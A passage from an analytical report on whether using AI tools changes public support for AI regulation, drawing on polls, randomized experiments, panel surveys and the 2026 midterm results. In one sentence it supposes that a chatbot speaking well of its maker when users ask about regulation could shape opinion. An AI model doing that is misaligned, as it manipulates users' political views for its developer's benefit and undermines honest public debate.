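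Rutgers found a similar rate of growth from a higher starting point. The share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Personal use rose from 45% to 68%, and use at work rose from 32% to 44% of employed adults. Nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, so some of the growth came from people who had little choice.

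### Four repeated questions

| Poll | Period | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Feb 2023 to Sept 2024 | AI should be more regulated | about 57% | 72% |
| James and Elbaum | July 2023 to Aug 2025 | Regulation is necessary to protect the public interest | lower | 59% |
| Quinnipiac University | April 2025 to March 2026 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
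| Navigator Research | Dec 2025 to Oct 2026 | There should be more regulation of AI | 60% | 66% |

The earliest rise in support for regulating AI was also the largest. YouGov (2024) asked Americans whether each of 40 industries should be more regulated, less regulated or left as it was, and compared the answers with those from February 2023. Support for regulating AI more had risen by 15 points, while views on most other industries had barely changed. The grocery industry had the next largest rise, at 8 points, and support for regulating professional sports more fell by 11 points. So Americans had not simply come to favor more regulation in general. About 1,100 people answered the AI question in 2024 (YouGov, *Regulation of Industries*, 2024). If the earlier sample was similar in size, the margin of error for the change is about 5 points.

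However, most Americans had still not used a chatbot by September 2024, so the 15-point change YouGov found must largely reflect what people read and heard about AI. That makes it poor evidence about the effects of using AI. Concern had also been growing before chatbots reached the public. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, surveyed Americans in 2018 and again in early 2023, and agreement that AI needs careful management rose by 8% between the two surveys (GovAI 2023).

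Echelon Insights' polling covers a longer period, in which voters also grew fonder of AI. James and Elbaum report that the share who were worried about it fell from 49% to 40%. In 2023, voters who expected AI to harm humanity outnumbered those who expected it to help by 3 points, but by 2025 those who expected it to help led by 10. Support for regulation still rose among both younger and older voters. By the end of the period, 59% thought regulation was necessary, while 27% thought it could do more harm than good. If growing fonder of AI generally made people want fewer rules, support should have fallen over those two years, unless something else pushed it up.

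Echelon's second poll came at a good time for AI's reputation. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, with the sharpest recent rise among young adults. The drop by 2025 might have suggested that Americans were warming to AI as they got used to it, but a year later the share was almost back to its 2023 level. Gallup's question wasn't about regulation, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about any comparison of only two dates.

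Quinnipiac University's two polls are the most useful for comparing use with support, because they measured both. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose by 5 points. The share who thought it was doing enough fell from 15% to 13%, and the rest of the rise came from people with no opinion. The second poll reached 1,397 adults by random dialling, with a reported margin of error of 3.3 points. If the first was about as precise, the margin for the change is 4.7 points, so the rise is only just larger than chance could explain.

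The 6-point rise that Navigator Research found over ten months is also slightly larger than its margin of error. Support rose most among Democrats, from 63% to 74%, compared with 59% to 61% among Republicans and 52% to 56% among independents. In Echelon's polls, however, support had grown most among Republicans. Since heavy use is about equally common in both parties, a general effect of using AI is unlikely to explain either pattern. Political attention is a more likely explanation for the recent rise. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Weekly use grew much more slowly in Navigator's surveys, from about half to 56%.

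### Polls that look like trends

Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest a much larger rise. In 2023, 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not, according to an AI Policy Institute poll in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In 2026, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. The 22-point difference does not measure a rise in support, because someone can want safety standards but dislike the idea of a new agency, and because "no regulation" is an unattractive alternative.

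Pew has repeated a question about AI every year since 2021, but it measures people's feelings about AI, not their support for regulation. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and Pew Research Center (2026) found the same share in June 2026. Use of ChatGPT more than doubled between the 2023 and 2026 surveys without any lasting fall in concern. The overall balance of opinion can also stay steady while some people become more excited and others more concerned. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that between September 2024 and late summer 2025 the share of voters excited about AI rose from 32% to 36% and the share concerned rose from 30% to 33%, while the share who felt both equally fell.

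Even when a question's wording stays the same, people may be answering a different question in a later poll. To answer the YouGov, Quinnipiac and Navigator questions, people compare the rules they want with the rules they think they have, and AI became far more capable between the first poll and the last. An AI user who wanted strict testing in 2023 and would now settle for something milder will still say the government isn't doing enough if she thinks current rules fall short of even that. James and Elbaum suggest a different reason why answers to Echelon's question may have shifted. That question set the public interest against the danger of harming a new industry, and by 2025 voters may no longer have thought of AI as new.

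### Britain and Switzerland

British answers moved in the same direction. Greenberg reports in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* that 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. This is a slightly odd measure of support, because someone already comfortable with AI may still want it regulated. NatCen, a British social research organisation, reports that people also became more concerned about five of six AI technologies between 2022/23 and 2024/25. Concern rose most, from 44% to 59%, about AI that assesses who is eligible for welfare.

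In a Swiss study, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, when 45% of respondents had tried it. Both times they explained AI with the same examples, then asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, including diagnosing a patient, granting a loan, choosing job candidates to interview and releasing a prisoner.

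| Share of answers, averaged over seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding is "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI deciding is "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Most people still wanted humans and AI to work together on these decisions, but that share fell from 72% to 67%. The questions are about acceptance rather than regulation, but someone who thinks only humans should decide on a prisoner's release would presumably welcome a rule requiring that.

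The study can't show that trying ChatGPT made Swiss people less accepting of AI, because Baumann and colleagues collected answers anonymously and compared the two waves as separate samples rather than tracking individuals. AI's share of Swiss news coverage also roughly tripled during the boom, which could also have affected opinion. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable while less educated people became more critical. If graduates were also the keenest to try ChatGPT, as seems likely, opinion changed most among the people who had used it least.

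### A fall too small to see

In Annenberg's summer survey, support for more regulation was 8 points lower among heavy users than among non-users. If use caused the whole gap, and every new user became 8 points less likely to want more regulation, the 16-point rise in use that Pew found would lower overall support by 0.16 × 8, or about 1.3 points.

An ordinary poll can't detect a change that small. When support is around 65%, two simple random samples of 1,000 people have a margin of error of about 4 points for the change between them. Reducing that margin to 1.3 points would take more than 10,000 people in each poll, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall would take about 22,000. Even Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults (2026) had a margin of error of 1.8 points for a single figure. With two polls of 1,000 people, newcomers would have to become about 26 points less likely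 to want regulation before the fall in overall support exceeded the margin of error. That assumes nothing else affected support, but YouGov found that it could rise by 15 points in 19 months.

The rising trends make a large effect on overall support very unlikely, though a small one is entirely possible. If newcomers became 50 points less likely to want more regulation, the same rise in use would lower overall support by 8 points. Support rose by 5 points in Quinnipiac's polls, so other events would have had to add 13. Swings of that size do happen, but it would be quite a coincidence if they had hidden the effect in every one of these polls.

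The 8-point figure may be too high. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 Americans in October 2026. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) gives the share of respondents at each level of AI use who said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

| AI use, October 2026 | Government is doing "too little" |
|---|---|
| Daily | 73% |
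| Weekly | 77% |
| Monthly | 78% |
| Less often | 84% |
| Never | 76% |

In this survey, the gap between daily users and non-users is only 3 points, which would make the fall in overall support about half a point. The most dissatisfied people were those who used AI less than once a month. If new users start out using AI occasionally and come to share the views of the survey's occasional users, the spread of AI could raise support at first and lower it only as people began using AI daily.

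But counting only newcomers may understate the effect, because many people who already used chatbots in 2024 probably rely on them more now. If their support for regulation also fell by 8 points, the drop would apply to all 49% of adults who use chatbots, and overall support would fall by about 4 points. That is near the limit of what two ordinary polls could detect, and other events could still hide it.

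### Why two national trends don't show who changed

AI use and support for regulation both rose, but that doesn't show that using AI makes people want more regulation. The people who took up AI may not be the ones who came to want more regulation. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures that describe only whole groups is known as the ecological fallacy.

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 60 want more regulation. Sixteen people then take up AI, and later 65 want more regulation.

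| People wanting more regulation | 16 new users | 84 other people | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| After, if using AI alarmed the newcomers | 14 | 51 | 65 |
| After, if the newcomers lost interest in rules | 5 | 60 | 65 |

In the last row, half of the new users who had wanted more regulation stopped wanting it, as people who worry about dependence would predict. Over the same period, a run of bad news persuaded ten of their neighbours to want it. The town's totals are the same in the last two rows, so a pollster who knows only the totals can't tell them apart.

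In Echelon's national figures, both optimism about AI and support for regulating it rose, but not necessarily among the same voters. The share expecting AI to help humanity rose sharply among voters with a college degree and hardly changed among those without one. Support for regulation grew most among Republicans. Much of the national change could therefore have come from graduates growing more hopeful and other people, many of them Republicans, growing keener on regulation.

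National totals can hide opposite shifts within the two parties. Pew found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, the share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Rutgers also found that the party with more confidence in AI became the one with less, while the overall figure hardly changed.

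Tracking support only among users doesn't solve the problem, because newcomers who had always wanted more regulation than the early enthusiasts would raise the average. The average could rise even while every user's support for regulation was falling.

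## Does using AI change what people want?

The experiment that most directly tests this question found that British adults who had just used ChatGPT were 8 percentage points less likely than others to say the government should limit some forms of AI. A later American trial found that AI tools made some people more comfortable with AI but did not measurably change their support for regulation. Both trials took less than an hour, so they can't show what years of use would do. But they avoid the main weakness of polls and national trends, because the researchers decided at random who used AI.

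### Three tasks with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an online experiment from July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom. The polling company YouGov asked 34,211 people whether they used ChatGPT and recruited the participants from the 5,350 who had their own account. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to work without it.

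The tasks resembled office work. Participants improved a harsh, badly spelled email about a dispute between colleagues, judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts about universal basic income, and answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school admission test. The top tenth of each group earned a bonus. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about AI and politics. The median participant took about 28 minutes to complete the whole survey.

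| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People like me are likely to benefit from AI" | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 (± 5.7) |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 (± 6.1) |
| "The government should limit the use of some forms of AI" | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 (± 5.9) |
| "AI poses a serious threat to humanity" | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 (± 6.1) |
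| AI, software or a robot is likely to replace me at work | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 (± 4.7) |

The treatment could plausibly have lowered support for limits by anything from 2 to 14 points. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even after a standard correction for measuring ten outcomes. Support fell among men and women, and among people with and without degrees, but the groups were too small to show whether it fell further in some than in others.

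A clear majority of the ChatGPT group still wanted limits. The figures also show only the share of people who agreed with each statement, so someone who went from agreeing to having no opinion counts the same as someone who came to oppose limits.

### Expecting to gain while others lose

Haslberger and colleagues had expected nearly the opposite, predicting that people who saw what ChatGPT could do would fear for their jobs, view AI more negatively and want more social protection. Only the third prediction came true. On a five-point scale, support for state-provided training was 0.21 points higher in the ChatGPT group. Support was also 0.14 points higher for guaranteed jobs and 0.13 points higher for a decent standard of living for the unemployed, but chance could more easily explain those differences.

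The researchers suggest that people who try ChatGPT expect to benefit from it themselves but worry that others will lose out through no fault of their own. Political scientists call such concern for society as a whole "sociotropic." If so, a person can want both fewer limits on AI and more help for the workers it displaces. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't test it.

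Participants' written answers are some evidence against the idea that using ChatGPT made people more worried about others. At the end of the survey, participants wrote what they thought mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. The researchers removed 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written. In the remaining answers, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly less about job losses and help for displaced workers, and slightly more about what AI still cannot do. If they had become more worried about others, they would presumably have written more about job losses.

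The tasks are another possible explanation. Both groups read the two texts about a universal basic income, but only the ChatGPT group also read ChatGPT's assessments of them. If those assessments tended to favour the text in support, they could have made people more supportive of government help in general. That would explain the social policy results even if people weren't concerned about other people's jobs, but it wouldn't explain why support for limiting AI fell.

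*Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2025), the version for the *Journal of European Public Policy*, makes a narrower claim about social policy than the 2024 version. According to the 2024 abstract, using ChatGPT made people more supportive of progressive social policy and moved them to the left. The 2025 abstract leaves out the move to the left and mentions only more support for "activating" policy, meaning measures such as retraining that help people into work. The move was about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers already had doubts about it in 2024. They suspected that people who had just endorsed several left-wing policies felt they should describe themselves as left-wing.

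The new abstract also leaves out the finding of more favourable attitudes to AI, but the journal version still seems to include the finding on limits. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of that version, reports that people who used ChatGPT were less likely to want the government to restrict AI.

### Would the effect last?

The experiment measured support for limits once, minutes after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. There is some reason to think it faded. Everyone in both groups already had a ChatGPT account, and most said they used it at least occasionally. If using ChatGPT for the first time permanently lowered support for limits, it had already done so for most people in both groups and would explain little of the difference between them. The effects of many sessions don't seem to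 add up either. If they did, support for regulation would be very low among people who use AI every day, but Annenberg's heavy users were at most 10 points less likely than other groups to say the government had done too little.

Both facts would fit an effect that wears off in hours or days. They would also fit an effect that comes from something people learn once, when they first try ChatGPT on serious work. Only 30% of the participants used ChatGPT weekly, and 23% said they never used it despite having an account, so many may not have learned this before the study. In that case, the effect could last, and it would be about as large as the use gap in Annenberg's polls.

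Half an hour can't make anybody dependent on a chatbot. It more likely changed people's beliefs about AI, since the ChatGPT group also saw it as less of a threat. If the new belief was justified, this change is closer to learning than to adaptation. Someone who rewrites an email with ChatGPT learns something about how useful it is, but very little about whether AI threatens humanity.

Another difficulty is that people in the comparison group knew the study was about generative AI, and the researchers told them not to use ChatGPT, although they all had accounts. This may have made ChatGPT seem like cheating, or reminded them of the public argument about AI, and so increased their support for limits. If so, part of the 8-point difference comes from being told not to use ChatGPT. A trial run of the survey included a group that heard nothing about AI beforehand, which could have helped test this.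 But many people in that group used ChatGPT anyway and gave poorer answers, so the researchers dropped the group.

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People who have just been asked to use ChatGPT might assume they are supposed to like it. That assumption could have affected their answers even though the researchers actually expected the tasks to alarm them.

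About two thirds of the sample were male and nearly 80% were graduates. Fewer than one in six of the people YouGov first approached had an account. Haslberger and colleagues argue that complete newcomers would probably have reacted more strongly, because ChatGPT would have surprised them more. But people who open an account out of curiosity may be easier to impress than people who never wanted one.

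ChatGPT's free version in July 2023 was also far weaker than the systems of 2026. It could help with an email, but it couldn't do a programmer's work for a day. Someone who watches a current system do that might become more enthusiastic about AI, or might start to fear for her job and want limits. According to the University of St.Gallen summary, people may fear more for their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

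### A trial with a question about regulation

In a newer trial, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) asked people about regulation before and after they used AI. In January 2025, they put 680 American adults into groups of five. Each group held three ten-minute online discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools built on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on draft comments, or ideas for starting a conversation.

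The table shows how much more each group's answers rose, on a 1-to-5 scale, than those of the groups without AI, after adjusting for traits such as age, education and party. The margins of error are 0.2 to 0.25 points.

| AI tool | Comfortable with AI on social media | AI-generated content is accurate and reliable | AI should be regulated to prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | +0.41 | +0.26 | 0.00 |
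| Suggested replies | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Feedback on drafts | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Conversation starters | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The chat assistant clearly made people more comfortable with AI and more trusting of what it writes, but there was no sign that it changed their support for regulation. Similarly, in the polls, users like AI far more than non-users do but want only slightly less regulation.

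However, the trial was too small to contradict the British result. Adjusted for how much people's answers vary, the British fall in support for limits would be about 0.2 points on this scale, which is within the margin of error for each tool. Averaged across the four tools, the effect on support for regulation is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is still about 0.2 points.

The wording of the questions may also matter. Participants rated the statement that AI should be regulated "to prevent misuse and ensure ethical use", which few people would reject even if they liked the chat assistant. The British question was about limiting the use of AI, which is closer to taking something away. In the earlier regression studies too, involvement with AI was associated with opposition mainly when the question was about slowing or stopping the technology.

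The experiment by Møller and colleagues also gave participants a reason to be wary of AI. Those with the chat assistant could write more easily, but they also had to read comments others had written with its help, and they rated the comments lower in quality than the groups without AI did. Someone using ChatGPT alone for office tasks experiences only the easier writing. People on the open internet also read what others write with AI, so someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still want rules for how other people use theirs.

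### Working for an algorithm

Researchers running a field experiment published in the *British Journal of Political Science* waited several days before measuring its results. In February 2023, they invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,502 completed all three surveys. In the first survey, they asked whether an algorithm should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and whom to give food stamps.

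Three days later, the workers learned which of two further jobs they had got. One paid $3 and supposedly required people who could see the bigger picture, while the other paid $1. Half of the workers read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a member of staff called Daniel or Danielle had. In fact, the researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and the work was the same in both. Workers read eight expert comments and rated how positive each was. Depending on the group, the comments were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of AI, or about fashion. Four to seven days after that, what appeared to be a different employer again asked the workers for their views on algorithms in public decisions.

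Having an algorithm as boss made no detectable difference to those views, even among workers it had turned down for the better job. But workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, and 73% later remembered that an algorithm had made the decision.

The expert comments did change people's views. Workers who had read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read critical ones were 8 points less likely. Initially sceptical workers also became more supportive of AI after reading favourable comments. The comments made little difference to views on parole and other punishments, where workers were most opposed to AI from the start.

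Being managed by AI is different from using it. Chatbot users choose when to use the chatbot, benefit from it themselves and may come to rely on it. Workers assigned to a job by an algorithm have no say in the matter and nothing to become attached to. If anything, workers who dislike being managed by an algorithm should want more protection from AI. The surveys also asked about the government's own use of AI, but someone could be happy for an algorithm to plan street lighting and still want strict rules for the companies that build such systems.

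The null result shows that people can react to AI in their own lives without drawing any conclusion about policy. The researchers suggest that the workers may not have connected the two. Many chatbot users may not either, since someone who asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets has little reason to think about testing requirements for AI companies.

### Does it matter what people talk about?

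A chatbot can also change a person's views on AI policy by discussing it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. Half of the policy topics concerned how chatbots should behave, such as whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations without telling that person.

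Of the people who discussed one of these chatbot topics, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Their average answers moved in similar directions to those of Americans who had debated the same proposals with each other and questioned experts in an earlier exercise. The answers of people who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so just using a chatbot for a few minutes did not have the same influence.

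The questions were about chatbot design, not government regulation, and the travel group was much smaller, so the study could have missed a small effect of use alone. But together with the expert comments in the field experiment, the result suggests that people change their minds about AI policy mainly because of what they read and hear about it. If so, a chatbot that speaks well of its maker when users ask about regulation could affect public opinion more than its convenience does. This persuasion would not depend on users having come to rely on AI.

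Other trials also test the effects of information. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial of how brief information about AI affects support for national and global AI governance. Haslberger, in *How do people reason about social protection in the age of AI?*, plans to separate the effects of experience and information, with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. Participants will do a task, watch a 90-second video of AI as a co-worker or a competitor, and watch a second video of experts' predictions. Watching AI do a task is a different experience from using it for a year.

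### Asking the same people twice

Of the surveys in this report that re-interviewed the same people, only the Annenberg Public Policy Center's asked about government regulation. It questioned 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026. The share who said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI rose by 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 7.1. Support for regulation probably rose, though the data don't quite rule out chance.

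Re-interviewing the same people makes a survey's estimate of change more precise, because stable differences between people cancel out. When Annenberg compared the two full samples as if they were unrelated, it found a rise of 2.5 points, with a wider range of −2.1 to 7.2. The re-interviews also show that opinion on AI can move quickly. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12.5 points in about four months, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country hardly changed.

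None of this shows whether using AI changed anyone's mind, because Annenberg asked about AI use both times but did not publish the results by how people's use changed. It could compare light users who became heavy users with light users who did not. If the first group's support for regulation fell relative to the second's, that would be some evidence that using AI lowers support, although a new job might have changed both their AI use and their politics.

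Even that comparison would be too imprecise to show much. If 150 people had moved from light to heavy use and 500 had remained light users, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 12 points, judging by the margin for the whole panel. That is larger than the effect in the British experiment. Reducing that margin to 5 points would require a panel about six times as large. Four months is also a short time for people to become dependent on AI, and the panel's reported AI use fell slightly over that period.

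### Eight weeks with Copilot

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) followed people for longer than either of the randomised trials of AI tools. In 2025, North Carolina's transport department gave about 175 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The researchers surveyed them before they got access and again in the eighth week, and analysed answers from 124 people.

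The employees found Copilot less useful than they had expected. In their written comments, worries about accuracy and privacy became less common, while worries about jobs and skills became more common. The survey had no questions about regulation, but these shifts suggest that using AI could lower support for some rules and raise it for others. An employee who has stopped worrying about privacy but worries more about her job may see less need for a data protection law and more need for rules about replacing workers.

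The study had no comparison group, so something other than Copilot may have caused these changes. News about layoffs could have made anyone more anxious about work that year. The employees also took compulsory training on privacy and were told not to enter confidential information, which may have reassured them more than using Copilot did.

Individual employees' attitudes changed more than the averages suggest. The researchers sorted employees into three groups by their initial attitudes. By the end, 68% of the most enthusiastic group had become less enthusiastic, while 40% of the sceptics had become more positive about Copilot. Some of this change would have happened anyway, because unusually high or low survey answers are partly due to chance, and people who give them tend to give more ordinary answers the next time.

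The fall in perceived usefulness doesn't depend on how the researchers grouped people. In the British experiment, by contrast, half an hour with ChatGPT left people more positive about AI. The two studies differed in their tools and questions. But if enthusiasm often fades after a few weeks of ordinary work, answers given minutes after a first serious try are a poor guide to what regular users will want.

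## Can a one-time poll show that preferences have adapted?

A one-time poll cannot show that preferences have adapted, because the same crosstab can appear whether or not anybody changed their mind.

A one-time poll can show a gap between AI users and non-users even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are relaxed about AI and half are wary, and that 60% of the relaxed people and 76% of the wary ones want more regulation. Three quarters of the relaxed people and one quarter of the wary ones then start using chatbots. The 500 users are 375 relaxed people, of whom 225 want more regulation, and 125 wary people, of whom 95 do. That makes 320 out of 500, or 64%. Among the 500 non-users, the same calculation gives 360, or 72%. The gap is 8 points, as large as the one Annenberg found between heavy users and non-users in the summer.

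In a second hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 250 are relaxed and 750 wary, with the same views as before. This time, taking up AI is unrelated to attitude, so the 500 users start out as 125 relaxed people and 375 wary ones, and 72% of the 500 want more regulation. Over the next few years, 250 of the wary users come to rely on their chatbots, stop worrying, and take on the views of relaxed people. As a result, 40 of them no longer want more regulation.

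| | Selection only | Adaptation only |
|---|---|---|
| Future users wanting more regulation, before chatbots | 64% | 72% |
| Future non-users wanting more regulation, before chatbots | 72% | 72% |
| Users wanting more regulation now | 64% | 64% |
| Non-users wanting more regulation now | 72% | 72% |
| Users who are relaxed about AI now | 75% | 75% |
| Non-users who are relaxed about AI now | 25% | 25% |

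Telling the two cases apart requires a measurement from before people started using AI. The cases differ only in the top row, which a poll taken now can't fill in, however many people it surveys. Asking whether people are relaxed or wary wouldn't help either, because those answers also match. Users' memories of what they used to think are too unreliable to replace the earlier measurement.

Real surveys have the same limitation. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) uses Pew data to relate use of generative AI to people's views of AI's impact, with controls for age, gender, race, education, income, region and ideology. The paper notes that its result cannot show whether use affects attitudes or attitudes affect use. The most striking gaps in the Washington AI Network's poll have the same problem. Among people who used AI several times a day, 43% said they would be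 more likely to support a candidate who used it to write speeches or advertisements, compared with 17% of all adults. Frequent use may make people more accepting of politicians who use AI, but people who were already more accepting may also be more likely to use it often.

### What each explanation predicts

Apart from selection and adaptation, confounders could produce a gap in support for regulation, and some of them differ a lot between users and non-users. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 43% of non-users were not working, compared with 26% of heavy users. In the summer, 41% of heavy users had heard, read or seen "a great deal" about AI, compared with 14% of non-users. News may matter more than employment, since the experiments suggest that what people read about AI changes their views on AI policy.

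Education and income could raise or lower support for regulating AI. A well-paid graduate may dislike regulation because she owns shares in technology companies, or favour it because she has read about how AI systems fail.

In the Rutgers survey, up to seven in ten people who used AI at work did so because their job required it. Their views on AI can't have led them directly to use it, though those views may have influenced which job they took. People at a firm that requires AI may also see rules on it as a threat to their pay.

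Finally, users may have learned something from using AI. The explanations make different predictions about support for regulation when people start using AI, when they stop, and when they never had a choice about using it.

| Explanation | People who start using AI | People who stop | People whose job requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | They already differed, and don't change | No change | Same views as people in similar jobs without the requirement |
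| Confounders | They change only if something else does, such as their income | No change, unless something else changes | They differ from other workers, but not from those with the same education, income and news habits |
| Learning | They change in either direction, depending on what they find | They keep the new view | They change as much as volunteers who have the same experiences |
| Adaptation | They want less regulation as they come to rely on AI, whatever they find | They want more again | They change if they come to rely on AI, but probably not if they resent it |

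The predictions about people who stop using AI look the most useful, because learning and adaptation predict different results for them. But the reason someone stops can also affect their views on regulation. If a man gives up his chatbot because it invented a legal case, and then wants more regulation, he seems to fit the adaptation prediction, even though he has learned something about the chatbot. It would be better to follow people who lost access for reasons unrelated to the tool's quality, such as an employer cancelling a subscription.

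A change that lasts is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey separates several processes that writers often lump together. In one, people keep a desire but cover it with distaste by dwelling on the faults of what they can't have. This reverses quickly because the desire never went away. In another, which Breakey names after the Stoics and Epicureans of the Hellenistic period, people give up a desire that was making them unhappy.

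An AI user who suppresses her wish for rules by dwelling on how clumsy regulators are might want rules again within weeks of losing access to her chatbot. A user who has truly given up the wish might not, which would make her look the same as someone who had learned that the rules were unnecessary. So a quick reversal is decent evidence of adaptation, but a lasting change isn't much evidence against it.

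### Why the absence of a gap proves little

Even if a poll finds that 68% of users and 68% of non-users want more regulation, users' preferences could still have adapted as they used AI.

People who favour regulation may have taken up AI more readily than others. This is plausible because people who follow AI closely probably try the tools early, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. If 76% of the users had wanted more regulation before they started, using AI could have lowered their support by 8 points and left no gap.

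Non-users may have adapted as well. Someone who never opens a chatbot may still get used to fast, cheap service from a bank, doctor and accountant who rely on AI. Support for regulation would then fall among both users and non-users, and only polls repeated over time could show it. National support has been rising, so a large fall of this kind is unlikely.

A ceiling effect can also hide a weaker wish for regulation, and misreported use blurs what is left of the gap.

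A person may also keep an opinion while caring less about it. Suppose 340 of 500 users and 340 of 500 non-users want more regulation, but only 20 of those users would change their vote over it, compared with 60 of those non-users. The crosstab would show no difference, yet the users would put a third as much pressure on politicians. Breakey describes something similar called resignation, in which people still have a desire but no longer act on it because they have learned from experience that nothing they do helps. An employee who thinks AI is coming whatever she says could tell pollsters that she wants strict rules but never mention it to a candidate.

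### How much does AI weigh in people's votes?

The American midterm elections of November 2026 give some idea of how much voters care, though mostly about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. How much voters appear to care depends on whether pollsters ask them to rate issues or rank them.

Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But in an NBC poll from October, only 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both results can be right, because a voter can rate ten issues as major factors but rank only one of them first. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked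 higher among voters' concerns. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that a Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

Christian Britschgi of Reason thinks the 3% is more impressive than it looks, since nobody would have named data centres in 2024. He adds that voters mainly fear higher electricity bills, so some of their anger will show up in polls as concern about the cost of living. That is a fair point, but it makes the exit poll a worse measure of interest in regulating AI. Someone angry about her electricity bill may not care whether companies test their models before release. Free Press Journal says the NBC question was about "AI and data centers", which would make it broader, but it still isn't a question about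 regulation.

Voters backed restrictions on data centres in 39 or 40 of 41 local ballot measures, depending on the count. These results don't show how strongly voters felt, because a voter can support a local ban without giving up anything else she wants from the election. Choosing a candidate is a better test of that, since she may have to weigh the issue against her party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Some of those candidates had also turned against data centres, so not every voter had to choose between party and issue.

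Campaign results are no easier to interpret. Democrats who ran partly on pausing data centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that year. According to Reason, those who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their opponents had already taken the same position.

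AI probably influences some votes, but less than the cost of living does. Russell and colleagues found that few Americans treated AI as a priority in December 2025, though by the following October about a fifth put it among their top five issues. None of these results separates AI users from other voters, so they can't show whether users have come to care less. Pollsters could find out cheaply by asking people to rank issues and publishing the answers broken down by AI use.

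### An effect of use may still be learning

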